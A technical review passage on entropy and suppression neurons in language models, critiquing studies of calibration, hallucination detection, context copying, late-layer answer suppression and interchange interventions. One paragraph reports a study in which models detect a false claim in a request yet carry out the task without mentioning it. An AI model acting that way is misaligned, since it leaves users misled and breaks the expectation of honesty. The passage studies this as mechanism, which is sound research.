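Stolfo and colleagues next tested whether induction heads cause the rise in activation. They switched heads off by forcing all their attention onto the first token, the usual attention sink. Switching off the strongest induction head, L5H1, reduced neuron 11.2378's average activation on the second pass from about 9 to about 4. Switching off either of the next two heads alone made little difference, but switching off both together with L5H1 brought the activation close to its first-pass level. Switching off control heads from the same layers, which also usually attend to the first token but don't do induction, had little effect.

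So induction heads drive the neuron, but they also make the model confident in the copied token. The neuron could be responding to the repetition or to the resulting confidence. It would work like a thermostat only if it responded to the confidence, since a thermostat measures the temperature it controls. If it responds to the repetition, it is relying on something that usually accompanies high confidence, without detecting the confidence itself.

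A further experiment supports the timer explanation. Stolfo and colleagues replaced L5H1's output with its average over the second pass. This removes most of the information about which token to copy but keeps whatever the head writes whenever text repeats. The neuron's activation fell only from about 9 to about 8. They conclude that much of the activation comes from a generic signal that induction has occurred. However, the other induction heads were still working, so the model may have remained confident. Recording entropy in the same runs would show whether the neuron stays active when confidence drops.

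The generic signal isn't enough on its own to activate the neurons. Adding the heads' average output on the first pass, where nothing had repeated, hardly raised their activations. For five of the six neurons, the heads seem to act mainly through later components, including head L11H8 and the feed-forward blocks in layers 8 to 10. Stolfo and colleagues suggest these components may combine the induction signal with a second signal from heads that detect duplicate tokens.

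### Is it hedging?

Stolfo and colleagues call neuron 11.2378 a hedging mechanism. They clipped it on ordinary C4 text and compared each token's loss before and after. The neuron slightly raised the loss where the model was right and greatly reduced it where the model was confidently wrong. In one passage, the model confidently predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", but the text continued differently, and the neuron's activity reduced the resulting loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B, 31.3228, showed the same pattern.

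Flattening any confident prediction would produce some of this pattern. If a neuron lowers the top token's probability from 99% to 95%, the loss rises by 0.04 when that token is correct. When it is wrong, the other tokens have five times as much probability as before, so the loss falls by 1.61. In this example, the neuron lowers the average loss only if more than about 2.5% of the 99% predictions are wrong.

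The experiment on repeated passages can't show that the hedge is worthwhile, because the second pass is an exact copy. After its first token, copying always gives the right next token, so greater caution generally makes the prediction worse. The natural repeats have a similar problem, because Stolfo and colleagues selected passages in which all six tokens recur, so the text could depart from the copy only after the sixth. A fair sample would include every place where a phrase starts to repeat, whether or not the repetition continues.

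Average loss on unselected text is more informative. An entropy neuron hardly changes token rankings, so if the natural variation in its activation lowers the average loss, it must be adding uncertainty in roughly the right places. Baroni and colleagues write that ablating any of their three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium raised the loss. That suggests a small net benefit, although they plot the "absolute change", so they may have discarded the sign.

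### Answers drawn from retrieved documents

Copying matters in retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers from documents supplied by a search system. Developers often use high entropy as a warning that such an answer may be a hallucination, meaning the documents don't support it. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *INTRYGUE*, argue that entropy neurons make this warning less reliable. Induction heads help the model copy the right answer, but they also activate entropy neurons, so a correct, well-supported answer can look uncertain.

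Their first evidence is correlational. They measured how strongly the top five induction heads attended to a single token, which indicates that the heads were inactive. Hallucinated answers had higher scores, with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.73. (AUROC is the chance that a random hallucinated answer scores higher than a random supported one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) When the heads were more active, most of the 15 neurons they examined in each model were more active too. Answer length might explain part of this correlation between heads and neurons. They used each neuron's highest activation in the answer, which tends to be larger in longer answers, and the heads' single-token score may well be lower in longer answers.

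The ablations are better evidence. On correct answers with strong induction activity, Kuleshova and colleagues replaced the output of the top five induction heads with its mean. The entropy neurons' activations shrank in all three models tested, while ablating five random heads made almost no difference. They also mean-ablated 30 entropy neurons on CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions about a passage, and compared this with ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer. Ablating the entropy neurons consistently lowered entropy, while ablating the random neurons hardly changed it. The random group was larger but had the smaller effect, which if anything makes the result more convincing. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the results were similar with 10 or 20 entropy neurons.

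A better control would match the random neurons on weight norm and typical activation. Kuleshova and colleagues chose entropy neurons by low LogitVar alone, without requiring a high norm or a high $\rho$, and they didn't freeze the divisor. Their neurons raise entropy on real answers, but the study assumes that they do so through the divisor. Tighidet and colleagues, who studied conflicts between memory and context, used $\rho$ as well as LogitVar, so the two groups may have selected different neurons.

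The claim that supported answers look uncertain is less secure. Ablating the induction heads raised entropy overall, so these heads add more confidence than the entropy neurons remove. To make entropy a worse signal of hallucination, the entropy neurons would have to raise it more on supported answers than on hallucinated ones. The direct test would be to ablate the entropy neurons and see whether entropy became a better detector of hallucinations.

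Kuleshova and colleagues instead multiplied entropy by the induction heads' resting score. With Mistral-7B on a set of long answers, this raised the AUROC from 0.67 for maximum entropy alone to 0.77. But the resting score alone reached 0.73, so the gain could come simply from adding a second useful signal. On CoQA, the version using averages had an AUROC within 0.01 of that of plain average entropy for five of the six models. Kuleshova and colleagues attribute the small gains to CoQA's short answers, which often need reasoning rather than copying.

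They also point to cases where Qwen3-8B's entropy indicated a hallucination and its induction heads indicated a supported answer. Only 8.1% of these answers were hallucinations, but the rate across all the model's answers on this dataset was only 14.6%, so this is a less dramatic failure of entropy than it seems.

### Has anyone shown calibration?

Stolfo and colleagues measured entropy and loss, but showing that these neurons serve a calibration function requires comparing the probabilities the model assigns with how often it is right. In their introduction, they write that they "believe" the neurons serve this function. Later in the paper, they write that they have shown it, and *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* treats it as demonstrated.

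Expected calibration error makes this comparison. The experimenter sorts $N$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by the probability of the top token and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where acc is the share of correct predictions in a bin and conf is their average probability. If a model is right 90% of the time when it is 99% sure, that bin has a gap of 0.09. Lowering its confidence to 90% would close the gap, but lowering it to 70% would make calibration worse, even though entropy rises in both cases.

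Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, measured this error on multiple-choice questions by applying the unembedding after every layer. In Phi-2, accuracy levelled off by about layer 26, but the calibration error kept rising until around layer 28, then fell over the last three layers. This fits the idea that late components correct overconfidence, though the correction seems to begin before the last layer, where Stolfo and colleagues looked for entropy neurons.

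Joshi and colleagues then removed the smallest 5%, 10% or 15% of the unembedding's singular values and found no clear rise in calibration error. This doesn't test entropy neurons, because they act by lengthening the residual vector before the normalisation, and changing the unembedding doesn't affect that length. A test would have to ablate the neurons themselves, or remove the null-space component before the normalisation computes its divisor. Joshi and colleagues also found a direction outside the null space that improved Phi-2's calibration when they added it to the residual stream. The finding didn't carry over to Mistral or LLaMA-2, but it suggests that entropy neurons aren't the only way to improve calibration.

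Another measure uses the whole distribution instead of just the top token. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) defines calibration error as the difference between a model's entropy and its log loss. If a model's average entropy is 2 nats and its average loss is 2.5, it is overconfident by this measure. Stolfo and colleagues already recorded both quantities, so the calculation would need no new runs. Positions with high and low activation need separate calculations, because overconfidence on repeated text could cancel underconfidence elsewhere.

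Splitting predictions by the neuron's original activation, as one would to test a year neuron, would also give convincing evidence here. If the model uses the entropy neuron, then with that neuron set to its mean, predictions made with about 99% confidence should be wrong more often where its original activation was high than where it was low.

The test should cover base models and chat models separately. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives theoretical reasons to expect calibration from ordinary next-token training, but finds no such reason for models trained with reinforcement learning. GPT-2 is a base model, whereas most of the models Kuleshova and colleagues studied are chat models. Even if a neuron raises entropy both before and after chat training, it could improve calibration before the training and harm it afterwards.

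## Testing whether late components hold back a known answer

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gives language models a list that repeats the word "apple" ten times and asks for the count. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, answers 14 when spaces separate the words and 10 when commas do. The model can evidently count to ten, so something in its last layers may be holding the answer back on the space-separated prompt, and suppression neurons and entropy neurons are natural candidates.

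A model may fail to give an answer for at least four reasons. The answer may be absent at the position where the model makes its prediction. It may be present, but other components raise a rival answer's logit more. A component may lower the answer's logit. Or the model may still rank the answer first but give it a lower probability, which is different from the confidence the model expresses in its text.

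The table shows each case for a vocabulary of three tokens: the correct answer, a rival, and one token that stands for everything else.

| Explanation | Logits before the last layers | Final logits | Final probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 2, 3, 2 | 2, 3, 2 | 21% |
| Outvoted | 4, 3, 2 | 4, 5, 2 | 26% |
| Actively lowered | 4, 3, 2 | 2, 3, 2 | 21% |
| Less confident | 4, 3, 2 | 2, 1.5, 1 | 51% |

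In this example, the final logits are the same whether the correct answer was absent or actively lowered, so the output alone can't distinguish the two cases. Outvoting the correct answer and lowering it both turn its lead of 1 over the rival into a deficit of 1. They differ only in how the correct answer compares with the rest of the vocabulary, so an experimenter has to measure each logit against the vocabulary's average as well as against the rival.

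When researchers have separated the two effects, raising a rival answer has often been stronger than lowering the original one. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) examined which tokens the attention layers raise and lower after a phrase such as "not Europe". Middle layers lowered "Europeans" and "europe" on some prompts, but more often raised suitable alternatives. The feed-forward blocks studied in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* also raised the answer they favoured by more than they lowered its rival.

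### What would show active lowering

To show that a component actively lowers a known answer, an experimenter must first show that the answer is decodable and already drives the prediction before the component acts. The component must then lower the answer's logit. Finally, undoing the component's contribution must restore the answer more often than undoing the contributions of matched controls, which are components of similar size and activity in the same layers.

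Researchers usually test whether an answer is decodable by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read it from the residual stream. A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the same information, and it can pick up something other than a decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) found the second problem in models that write out their reasoning before answering. At layers 20, 24 and 28, the probe identified the answer that the text was about to mention next with 91–97% accuracy, but it identified the final answer with only about 20% accuracy. If the next answer mentioned happened to be the final one, a researcher could easily mistake the first signal for the second. The probe could detect final-answer signals, even weak ones, when the researchers planted them.

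The logit lens tests more directly whether an answer drives the prediction. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream after an earlier layer, which shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers did nothing. If the correct answer ranks first after layer 24 but not after layer 26, layers 25 and 26 may have lowered its logit, though they could equally have raised a rival's. A low rank after an early layer is less informative, because early layers may store the answer in a form that the unembedding can't yet decode.

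Late layers can also restore a correct answer, so we can't assume that they usually hold answers back. *Wrong Before Right* (2026) scaled down the contribution of the last 15% of layers. This caused errors mainly on questions where the correct answer had become less favored in the middle layers, so the late layers had been restoring it. When models answered scenario questions freely, the difference between those questions and the others was not statistically significant (50% against 36%), but another method of reading out the answers gave a significant difference in both models tested.

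### False statements in the prompt

Tighidet and colleagues tested whether entropy neurons affect whether a model answers from a fact it learned in training or from a false statement in the prompt. A typical prompt is "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". "Italy" counts as a context-based answer, and "France" counts as a memory-based one if the model gives it without the false statement. Any other answer counts as neither. For each fact, they used the three false answers to which the model assigned the lowest probability, so that it was unlikely to have learned them in training.

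They used greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable token. They then mean-ablated all the selected entropy neurons together and recorded whether the source of the answer changed. The global transition score is the share of all prompts on which it did. The conversion ratio for a source is the share of prompts that switched to it, out of those that had used another source. The transition score is narrower:

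$$\mathrm{TS}(K, K') = \frac{\text{number of prompts that moved from source } K \text{ to } K'}{\text{number of prompts that used } K \text{ before the ablation}}$$

As a control, they repeated the ablation with 100 random sets of other neurons, each as large as the entropy set. The table gives the entropy neurons' percentile rank among these sets by global transition score. It also gives two of their transition scores, with the average for the random sets in brackets.

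| Model | Percentile rank | Memory to context | Neither to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 98 | 0.0% (1.2%) | 3.3% (0.4%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 92.5 | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.0% (0.7%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 99 | 0.4% (0.2%) | 2.5% (0.3%) |
| Mistral-7B | 91 | 2.2% (0.6%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 99 | 0.5% (0.9%) | 6.2% (0.2%) |

According to the paper's conclusion, the entropy neurons are consistently in the top 1% of the control distribution across models. That is about right for GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Llama-3-8B, but in Mistral-7B about nine of the 100 random sets changed the source at least as often as the entropy neurons did. A high rank also doesn't imply a large effect, since the source changed on only 1.0% of prompts in Phi-1.5 and on 0.5% or fewer in each of the other models.

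Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying from the context, and they illustrate this with a model that switches its answer from "France" to "Italy". Only the scores for switching from memory to context test this. In Phi-1.5, ablating entropy neurons switched 0.4% of memory-based answers to the context's answer, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. In GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-3-8B, it switched fewer answers than ablating random neurons did. The 2.5% they cite for Phi-1.5 covers answers that matched neither memory nor the context before the ablation.

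A switch from "neither" is hard to interpret because that category mixes guesses with facts the model has learned. After a false statement that Harney County has its capital in Taiwan, Llama-3-8B answered "Burns". This counted as "neither" because the model's answer without the false statement had been "Oregon", but Burns is the seat of Harney County, Oregon. Some of the 6.2% in Llama-3-8B may therefore be switches from memory, and reading the answers that switched would show how many.

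The replacement value is also a problem. Tighidet and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over the same set of prompts, all of which repeat a phrase, so the average may already include much of the neurons' response to repetition. The ranks changed a lot when they tried other values. Llama-3-8B's fell from 99 with the mean to 84 with the median and 60.5 with the most common value. In GPT-2, using the most common value changed the source on 93.8% of prompts, which suggests that the intervention put the model into a state that ordinary text would rarely produce.

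A single false statement may also be a poor way to study competition between memory and context, at least in recent models. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five of them on factual questions, such as who directed a film. Given one contradicting sentence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had already given their own answers, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Having the model answer first would therefore produce many more memory-based answers, which are the answers an ablation has to switch.

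Nobody outside the companies can ablate neurons in those two models, but Jeripity Venkata also tested models with downloadable weights. One of them, Llama 4 Maverick, followed the false sentence only 72% of the time on well-known facts, even when it had not answered first. Telling the five models to use their own knowledge cut the rate at which they followed the sentence to between 6% and 71%. An experimenter could keep the fact and the false sentence the same, change only this instruction, and see whether the entropy neurons' activations change with the answer.

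### Rescaling can't change a greedy answer in Llama-3-8B

Greedy decoding creates a deeper problem for the claim that entropy neurons inhibit copying. Llama-3-8B uses RMSNorm, which adds no offset after dividing, and its unembedding adds no bias to the logits. Suppose that an ablation changes the final residual vector from $\mathbf{x}$ to $\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\delta}$. The gap between the logits of tokens $a$ and $b$ becomes

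$$\ell_a - \ell_b = \frac{(\mathbf{u}_a - \mathbf{u}_b)\cdot(\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\delta})}{\mathrm{RMS}(\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\delta})}$$

where $\mathbf{u}_a$ and $\mathbf{u}_b$ are the tokens' unembedding rows, with RMSNorm's learned rescaling folded in. The divisor is always positive, so it can shrink or enlarge the gap but can't reverse it. If $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ lies entirely in directions that the unembedding maps to zero, the numerator doesn't change either. The top token then stays the same however much the entropy changes.

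This also holds for answers of several tokens. The ablated neurons are in the last layer, so they can affect later positions only through the tokens the model outputs. As long as those tokens are unchanged, each new prediction starts from the same text.

Every switch in Llama-3-8B must therefore have come from the part of $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ outside the exact null space, which is the neurons' remaining direct effect. For example, if "France" leads "Italy" by 0.05 before normalisation, a direct effect of 0.08 in favour of "Italy" is enough to change the answer. Effects this small can change the answer only when the lead is also small, so the prompts that switched should have had small leads in the unaltered run. Mistral-7B and LLaMA2 7B have the same design, so the few top-token changes that Stolfo and colleagues recorded when they ablated entropy neurons in LLaMA2 7B must have the same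 cause.

Freezing the divisor during the ablation would be a simple check on the code. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, freezing should not change the greedy answers. If the answers differ by more than rounding errors could explain, the code has a mistake.

The argument doesn't apply to GPT-2, Pythia or Phi-1.5, because LayerNorm's learned offset gives each logit a fixed part that doesn't shrink as the divisor grows. Phi-1.5 also adds a bias to each logit. Suppose the text contributes 4.0 to one token's logit and 3.0 to another's, and the fixed parts are 0 and 0.8. The logits are then 4.0 and 3.8, so the first token leads. If the divisor grows by 40%, the logits fall to 2.86 and 2.94, and the second token leads.

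The fixed part is the same for every text, so it can't by itself favour memory over context. It could explain some of the switches from "neither" to context, but not all of them, because the largest switch of this kind was in Llama-3-8B, which has no fixed part. In models that have one, entropy neurons that enlarge the divisor give the fixed part more weight, which may favour generic words. Ablating these neurons would strengthen the candidate that the text supports most, which on these prompts is often the copied word.

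The label "inhibits context copying" therefore needs qualifying. For Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, it would be more accurate to say that the neurons have a small direct effect that sometimes changes the answer when the top candidates are close. Any effect they had on the greedy answers didn't come from regulating confidence. For the other three models, the experiment would have to be repeated with the divisor frozen to show whether the neurons acted directly or by regulating confidence.

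Entropy neurons could make more difference when a model samples from its output probabilities, as many chat services do. Suppose only two answers are plausible and the copied answer leads the remembered one by 2 logits, so the model gives the copied answer 88% of the time. Dividing the logits by 1.25 reduces this to 83%. If the remembered answer leads by 2 instead, the same rescaling raises the rate of copying from 12% to 17%. A pure confidence mechanism makes whichever answer is behind more likely, so it would reduce copying on a set of prompts only if the copied answer were usually ahead.

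### Counting letters

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, argue that late layers suppress a known answer in a much simpler task, counting how many times a letter appears in a word, such as "i" in "distribution". They tested base and chat versions of LLaMA 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. On 10,000 prompts balanced between the answers 1, 2 and 3, the base models did little better than chance. Qwen and Gemma usually answered 1 whatever the word, while LLaMA spread its answers almost evenly.

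Linear probes did far better than the models. At the last token of the word, they recovered the correct count with more than 80% accuracy at most layers, on words not in their training data. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy was lower at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. The first explanation, that the count is sometimes missing or degraded at that position, therefore remains possible.

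To locate the suppression, Datta and colleagues used the logit lens and tracked a probability gap:

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{the model's answer}) - P(\text{the correct answer})$$

In Qwen2.5-3B, they attribute 4 percentage points of this gap to the feed-forward block in the second-to-last layer, 9 to the last layer's attention heads, and 8 to its feed-forward block. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, almost the whole effect, about 7.5 points, came from the last feed-forward block.

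Datta and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is a proxy, because it grows both when the wrong answer gains probability and when the correct one loses it. In the three-token example at the start of this section, outvoting moves the gap from −42 to +45 points and active lowering moves it from −42 to +36, so a growing gap is not evidence for active lowering over outvoting.

Their own figures may point towards outvoting. They write that the final layer raises the probability of the model's habitual answer by about 30% in Qwen and 7% in LLaMA. If these are percentage points on the same prompts, the correct answer in Qwen must have gained about 13 points, because the gap between the two answers grew by only 17. In LLaMA, the correct answer lost less than one point. However, the wording is loose, and the 30% may itself be a change in the gap. Plotting the two probabilities separately would show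 whether the correct answer became more or less likely.

Another problem is that Datta and colleagues computed the gap only on prompts that the model got wrong, so the gap had to be positive at the end. In the middle layers, a logit lens often gives no digit much probability, which makes the gap close to zero. The gap then has to grow somewhere as the model settles on a digit, even if the correct count never led at any layer. A model that had no information about the count could therefore produce a similar plot.

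They also used activation patching (also called interchange intervention). Copying the output of head 4 in layer 32 of Qwen2.5-3B from a prompt with the relevant answer lowered the preference for that answer by 10–15% of the difference between the two runs. They describe this as a final-layer head, although the model has 36 layers. The result is evidence of a suppressing component, but it comes from prompts where the model already favoured the correct count, whereas the logit-lens results come from its errors. A head that lowers whatever answer the model favours, as head L10H7 does in GPT-2 Small, would produce the same result and might be just as likely to suppress a wrong count.

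Datta and colleagues didn't report removing these components to see whether the correct answers returned. Such a test needs a baseline for chance. If an ablation stops Qwen from always answering 1 and the model then picks 2 or 3 at random, it will get about half of the prompts with those answers right without using any information about the letters. Recovered answers would support suppression only if their accuracy exceeded this level and they tracked the counts that the probe decodes.

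### Does removing a late component restore the answer?

In the study of repeated words, Venkatesh did remove the suspected component. Llama-3.2-1B answers 8 for a list of ten apples, and the logit lens shows the feed-forward block in layer 14 of 16 writing that answer. Setting the block's output to zero changed the answer, but never to 10. The block is therefore a cause of this error, but the experiment doesn't show that it was holding back the correct count.

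The logit lens supports the same conclusion. Before the block acted, the highest-ranked number was 12, so the block replaced one wrong answer with another. A linear probe predicted the count almost perfectly from the first layer onwards, but this doesn't establish that the model knew the count. Every extra word makes the prompt longer, so the probe could have used the prompt's length instead. Replacing some of the apples with other words while keeping the length fixed would test whether the probe tracks the count or the length.

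Llama-3.2-3B is a better candidate for a withheld answer. Under the logit lens, its top answer is 14 at layer 22, the correct count of 10 at layers 24 and 25, and 14 again after the feed-forward block in layer 26. Ablation in this model moved the logits towards the correct answer, and the model answered correctly when the list had commas. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that the model had the correct count and that late blocks overrode it. They don't show whether those blocks lowered the logit for 10 or only raised the logit for 14.

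*From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) found similar late reversals when models worked out what a piece of code does. In 84 cases, a wrong digit overtook the correct one in the late layers and stayed ahead. Removing what the model had written along the direction separating the two digits restored only some of the correct answers. Removing single layers had little effect, so the wrong digit seems to come from several late layers. Models differed in whether attention or feed-forward blocks contributed more.

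Removing that direction favours the correct digit by construction, so the result needs a comparison with other directions and with answers that were already correct. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, make both comparisons in a study of mathematical sign errors. They collected solutions in which a model wrote one wrong plus or minus sign and did the rest of the arithmetic correctly. In all five models they tested, feed-forward blocks in the last quarter of the network contributed most to producing the sign.

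Subtracting a single "sign direction" from the residual stream of Llama-3.3-70B corrected 13 of 14 errors in which the model had wrongly written a minus sign during integration by parts. Random directions of matched size and interventions at control layers had no effect. This result meets the standard for restoring an answer much better than the counting studies do.

In tests on correct solutions in Llama-3.3-70B, the same intervention broke correct minus signs but left all 72 correct plus signs intact. The direction therefore promotes minus signs, whether or not a minus is right. Without these tests, one might have concluded that it suppresses correct answers.

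Agarwal and colleagues also show why a failed restoration is hard to interpret. In Phi-4, the sign was written equally late, but the intervention corrected almost nothing. About 15 layers contributed to the sign, and the chosen sign's median lead was 17.8 logits, so changing one direction wasn't enough. Self-repair could also hide an effect. In Qwen-2.5-72B, layers 75 and 78 push towards a minus regardless of the right answer, while layer 77 pushes the other way, most strongly when the answer is a plus. Ablating all three together could therefore change little even though each has a large effect.

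### Answers that never reach the last layers

Chat models often decline to answer because of a process well before the last layers. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, a group of "can't answer" features (each usually a combination of many neurons) is active by default when a user asks a question. Other features respond to people and topics the model recognises, and they switch off the "can't answer" features. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person, it apologises and says it can't find a record of him.

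Activating the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin makes the model name a seemingly random sport. Inhibiting them on the question about Jordan sometimes makes it use words that suggest uncertainty. This supports the proposed circuit, but activating the "unknown name" features isn't enough to make the model refuse to answer about Jordan. The interventions also have to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, so the known features are probably only part of the mechanism.

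Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found similar features in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. They searched for features that were active on one group but not the other. In Gemma 2 2B, the features separated the two groups best around layer 9 of 26.

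They tested the features on 100 questions about unknown items. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly every time, with random features as a control. They also altered the model's weights so that no component could write along the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. The weight change tells us more about how the model normally works, because strengthening the feature meant adding vectors about twice as long as the residual vector.

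Ferrando and colleagues traced part of the effect to attention heads that normally move facts about an item to the position where the model answers. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made these heads attend less to the item, even for items the model could normally answer questions about. A fact can therefore be stored in the weights but never reach the residual stream at the answer position. Of the four explanations, this is the one in which the answer is absent at that position, so ablating a last-layer neuron could not bring it back.

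Failures to correct a user can also begin before the last layers. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) studied requests that contain a false claim, such as an instruction to write something based on it. The models could detect the error but often carried out the task without mentioning it. In these cases, attention to the false claim was about 0.6 times its usual level in the early layers, and the model was already heading towards compliance by the middle layers. Attention to the claim rose to more than twice its usual level in layers 19 to 27, but the response didn't change.

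Claude 3.5 Haiku has late features that resemble suppression neurons. One activates just before the model is likely to write "Austin" and lowers that word's logit. Such features are common in the model's late layers and may regulate its confidence, but their exact role is unknown. Researchers could test whether this feature ever holds back a known answer by switching it off on prompts where "Austin" is correct but narrowly loses to another word, then comparing the effect with that of switching off equally active late features.

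## Designing an interchange test for each label

Switching off a component can show that it matters, but a function label also implies what should happen when the component takes a different value. If neuron 11.2378 regulates confidence, an experimenter should be able to predict how the model's output will change when they give the neuron the activation it had on another text. Causal abstraction provides the rules for making that prediction.

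### Turning a label into a prediction

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with an imaginary network that adds three digits. A person might add the first two digits, then the third. The high-level model is a small causal model of this procedure, with an intermediate variable $S$ for the sum of the first two digits. The alignment is a hypothesis about where the network stores $S$, such as in a particular group of neurons.

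Suppose the base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 5, 6. Setting $S$ to its source value of 9 in the high-level model gives 9 + 3 = 12. If the hypothesis is right, the network should also output 12 when the experimenter runs it on the base but copies in the neurons' activations from the source. It would instead output 6, the base's answer, if the neurons did nothing, and 15, the source's answer, if they carried the whole answer.

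However, this pair can't show which two digits the neurons combine. If the neurons stored the sum of the last two, the swap would give 1 + 11, which is also 12. A source of 4, 7, 9 distinguishes the two hypotheses, because the original implies 14 and the rival implies 17.

The high-level model is an exact abstraction only if the outputs match for every possible swap. Trained networks rarely achieve this, so researchers report a score. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define interchange intervention accuracy as the share of swaps for which the network and the high-level model give the same output:

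$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbb{1}\left[\mathcal{N}_{L\leftarrow s}(b) = \mathcal{H}_{Z\leftarrow s}(b)\right]$$

For each of the $N$ pairs, $\mathcal{N}_{L\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on base $b$ when location $L$ takes its value from source $s$. Similarly, $\mathcal{H}_{Z\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the high-level model's output on $b$ when the aligned variable $Z$ takes its value from $s$.

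If the swap shouldn't change the output for 80 of 100 input pairs, a neuron that does nothing scores 80%. Geiger and colleagues (2021) therefore concentrated on "impactful" pairs, for which the swap changes the high-level model's output. Even a high score on those pairs supports the alignment only for the inputs tested.

### Why swap rather than ablate?

An ablation corresponds to a high-level model with an on/off variable for whether the experimenter has removed something. In their theory paper, Geiger and colleagues conclude that ablations can test whether a model uses a concept but not how it uses it. For example, a fall in entropy when we ablate a neuron is compatible with many accounts of what the neuron normally does. A swap requires the experimenter to choose between these accounts, because each implies a particular new output.

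The result of an ablation also depends, sometimes completely, on the replacement value. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes neurons associated with English whose average activation on English text was close to zero. Setting them to zero did no detectable damage, but setting them to their average on other languages, about 1.5 standard deviations away, had the full effect.

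The opposite error is also possible. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, using two-option questions about capital cities. Setting these neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed the lead by about 1% or less, even when the other question had a different correct option. The activations were nearly the same on every question, so the neurons seem to supply a constant signal that the answer depends on, and there was no evidence that they carry anything specific to a question.

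An entropy neuron that only added a constant bias could pass a zero-ablation test in the same way, but a swap would change nothing.

*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses swaps partly because they give the component only values that it has on real inputs. The combination may still be unnatural, since perhaps no real text produces the source's activation together with the rest of the base's activations. This matters less for a neuron in the last layer, where only the normalisation and the unembedding follow.

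### A high-level model for an entropy neuron

Let $R$ be the length of the final residual vector without the neuron's contribution, and let $a$ be the length of that contribution (its activation times its weight norm). A simple high-level model is

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{\mathbf{z}}{T}\right), \qquad T = \sqrt{R^2 + a^2}$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ contains the tokens' scores before the final normalisation divides them. $T$ works like the temperature setting of a chatbot, in that a larger value flattens the distribution. The formula assumes that the neuron writes only into the effective null space and at right angles to the rest of the vector. If it doesn't write at right angles, $T$ needs the extra term from the general formula for the squared length.

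Suppose that the neuron contributes 2 in the base and 10 in the source. In the swap, $\mathbf{z}$ and $R$ keep their base values and only $a$ changes, so every logit is multiplied by

$$\sqrt{\frac{R^2 + 2^2}{R^2 + 10^2}}$$

The result depends on the length of the rest of the base vector. The table shows two bases that both start with logits of 4, 2 and 0.

| Length of the rest ($R$) | Total length before and after | Logits multiplied by | Entropy before and after (nats) |
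|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.2, 14.1 | 0.72 | 0.44, 0.65 |
| 40 | 40.0, 41.2 | 0.97 | 0.44, 0.46 |

The swap should therefore change the entropy and the top token's probability, which falls from 87% to 77% on the shorter base. It should preserve the ranking of the tokens and the proportions between logit gaps, though only approximately in models with LayerNorm, because of the learned offset. If the experimenter also freezes the divisor at its base value, the swap should have no effect. Freezing the divisor makes the test a form of path patching, in which a swapped value can act only through chosen connections.

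### How the wording decides the verdict

Suppose the source text had an entropy of 1.0 nats. If the neuron were "carrying the model's confidence", the swap should bring both bases to about 1.0, but they reach only 0.65 and 0.46. The label fails the test even though the neuron works exactly as the high-level model describes. It would fail even if the neuron set the whole of $T$, because the scores still come from the base.

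On repeated text, the label even implies the wrong direction for the change in confidence. Neuron 11.2378 is more active on the second pass, where GPT-2 Small is more confident. Copying its activation from the second pass to a position on the first should make the model less confident, although the activation came from a confident prediction.

The label "rescales the logits by an amount fixed by its own activation" also fails, because the same activation multiplies the logits by 0.72 on one base and 0.97 on the other. The label "rescales the logits by an amount that depends on the base" can pass, but any rescaling would satisfy it. The formula makes the second label testable by giving the amount of rescaling to expect on each base.

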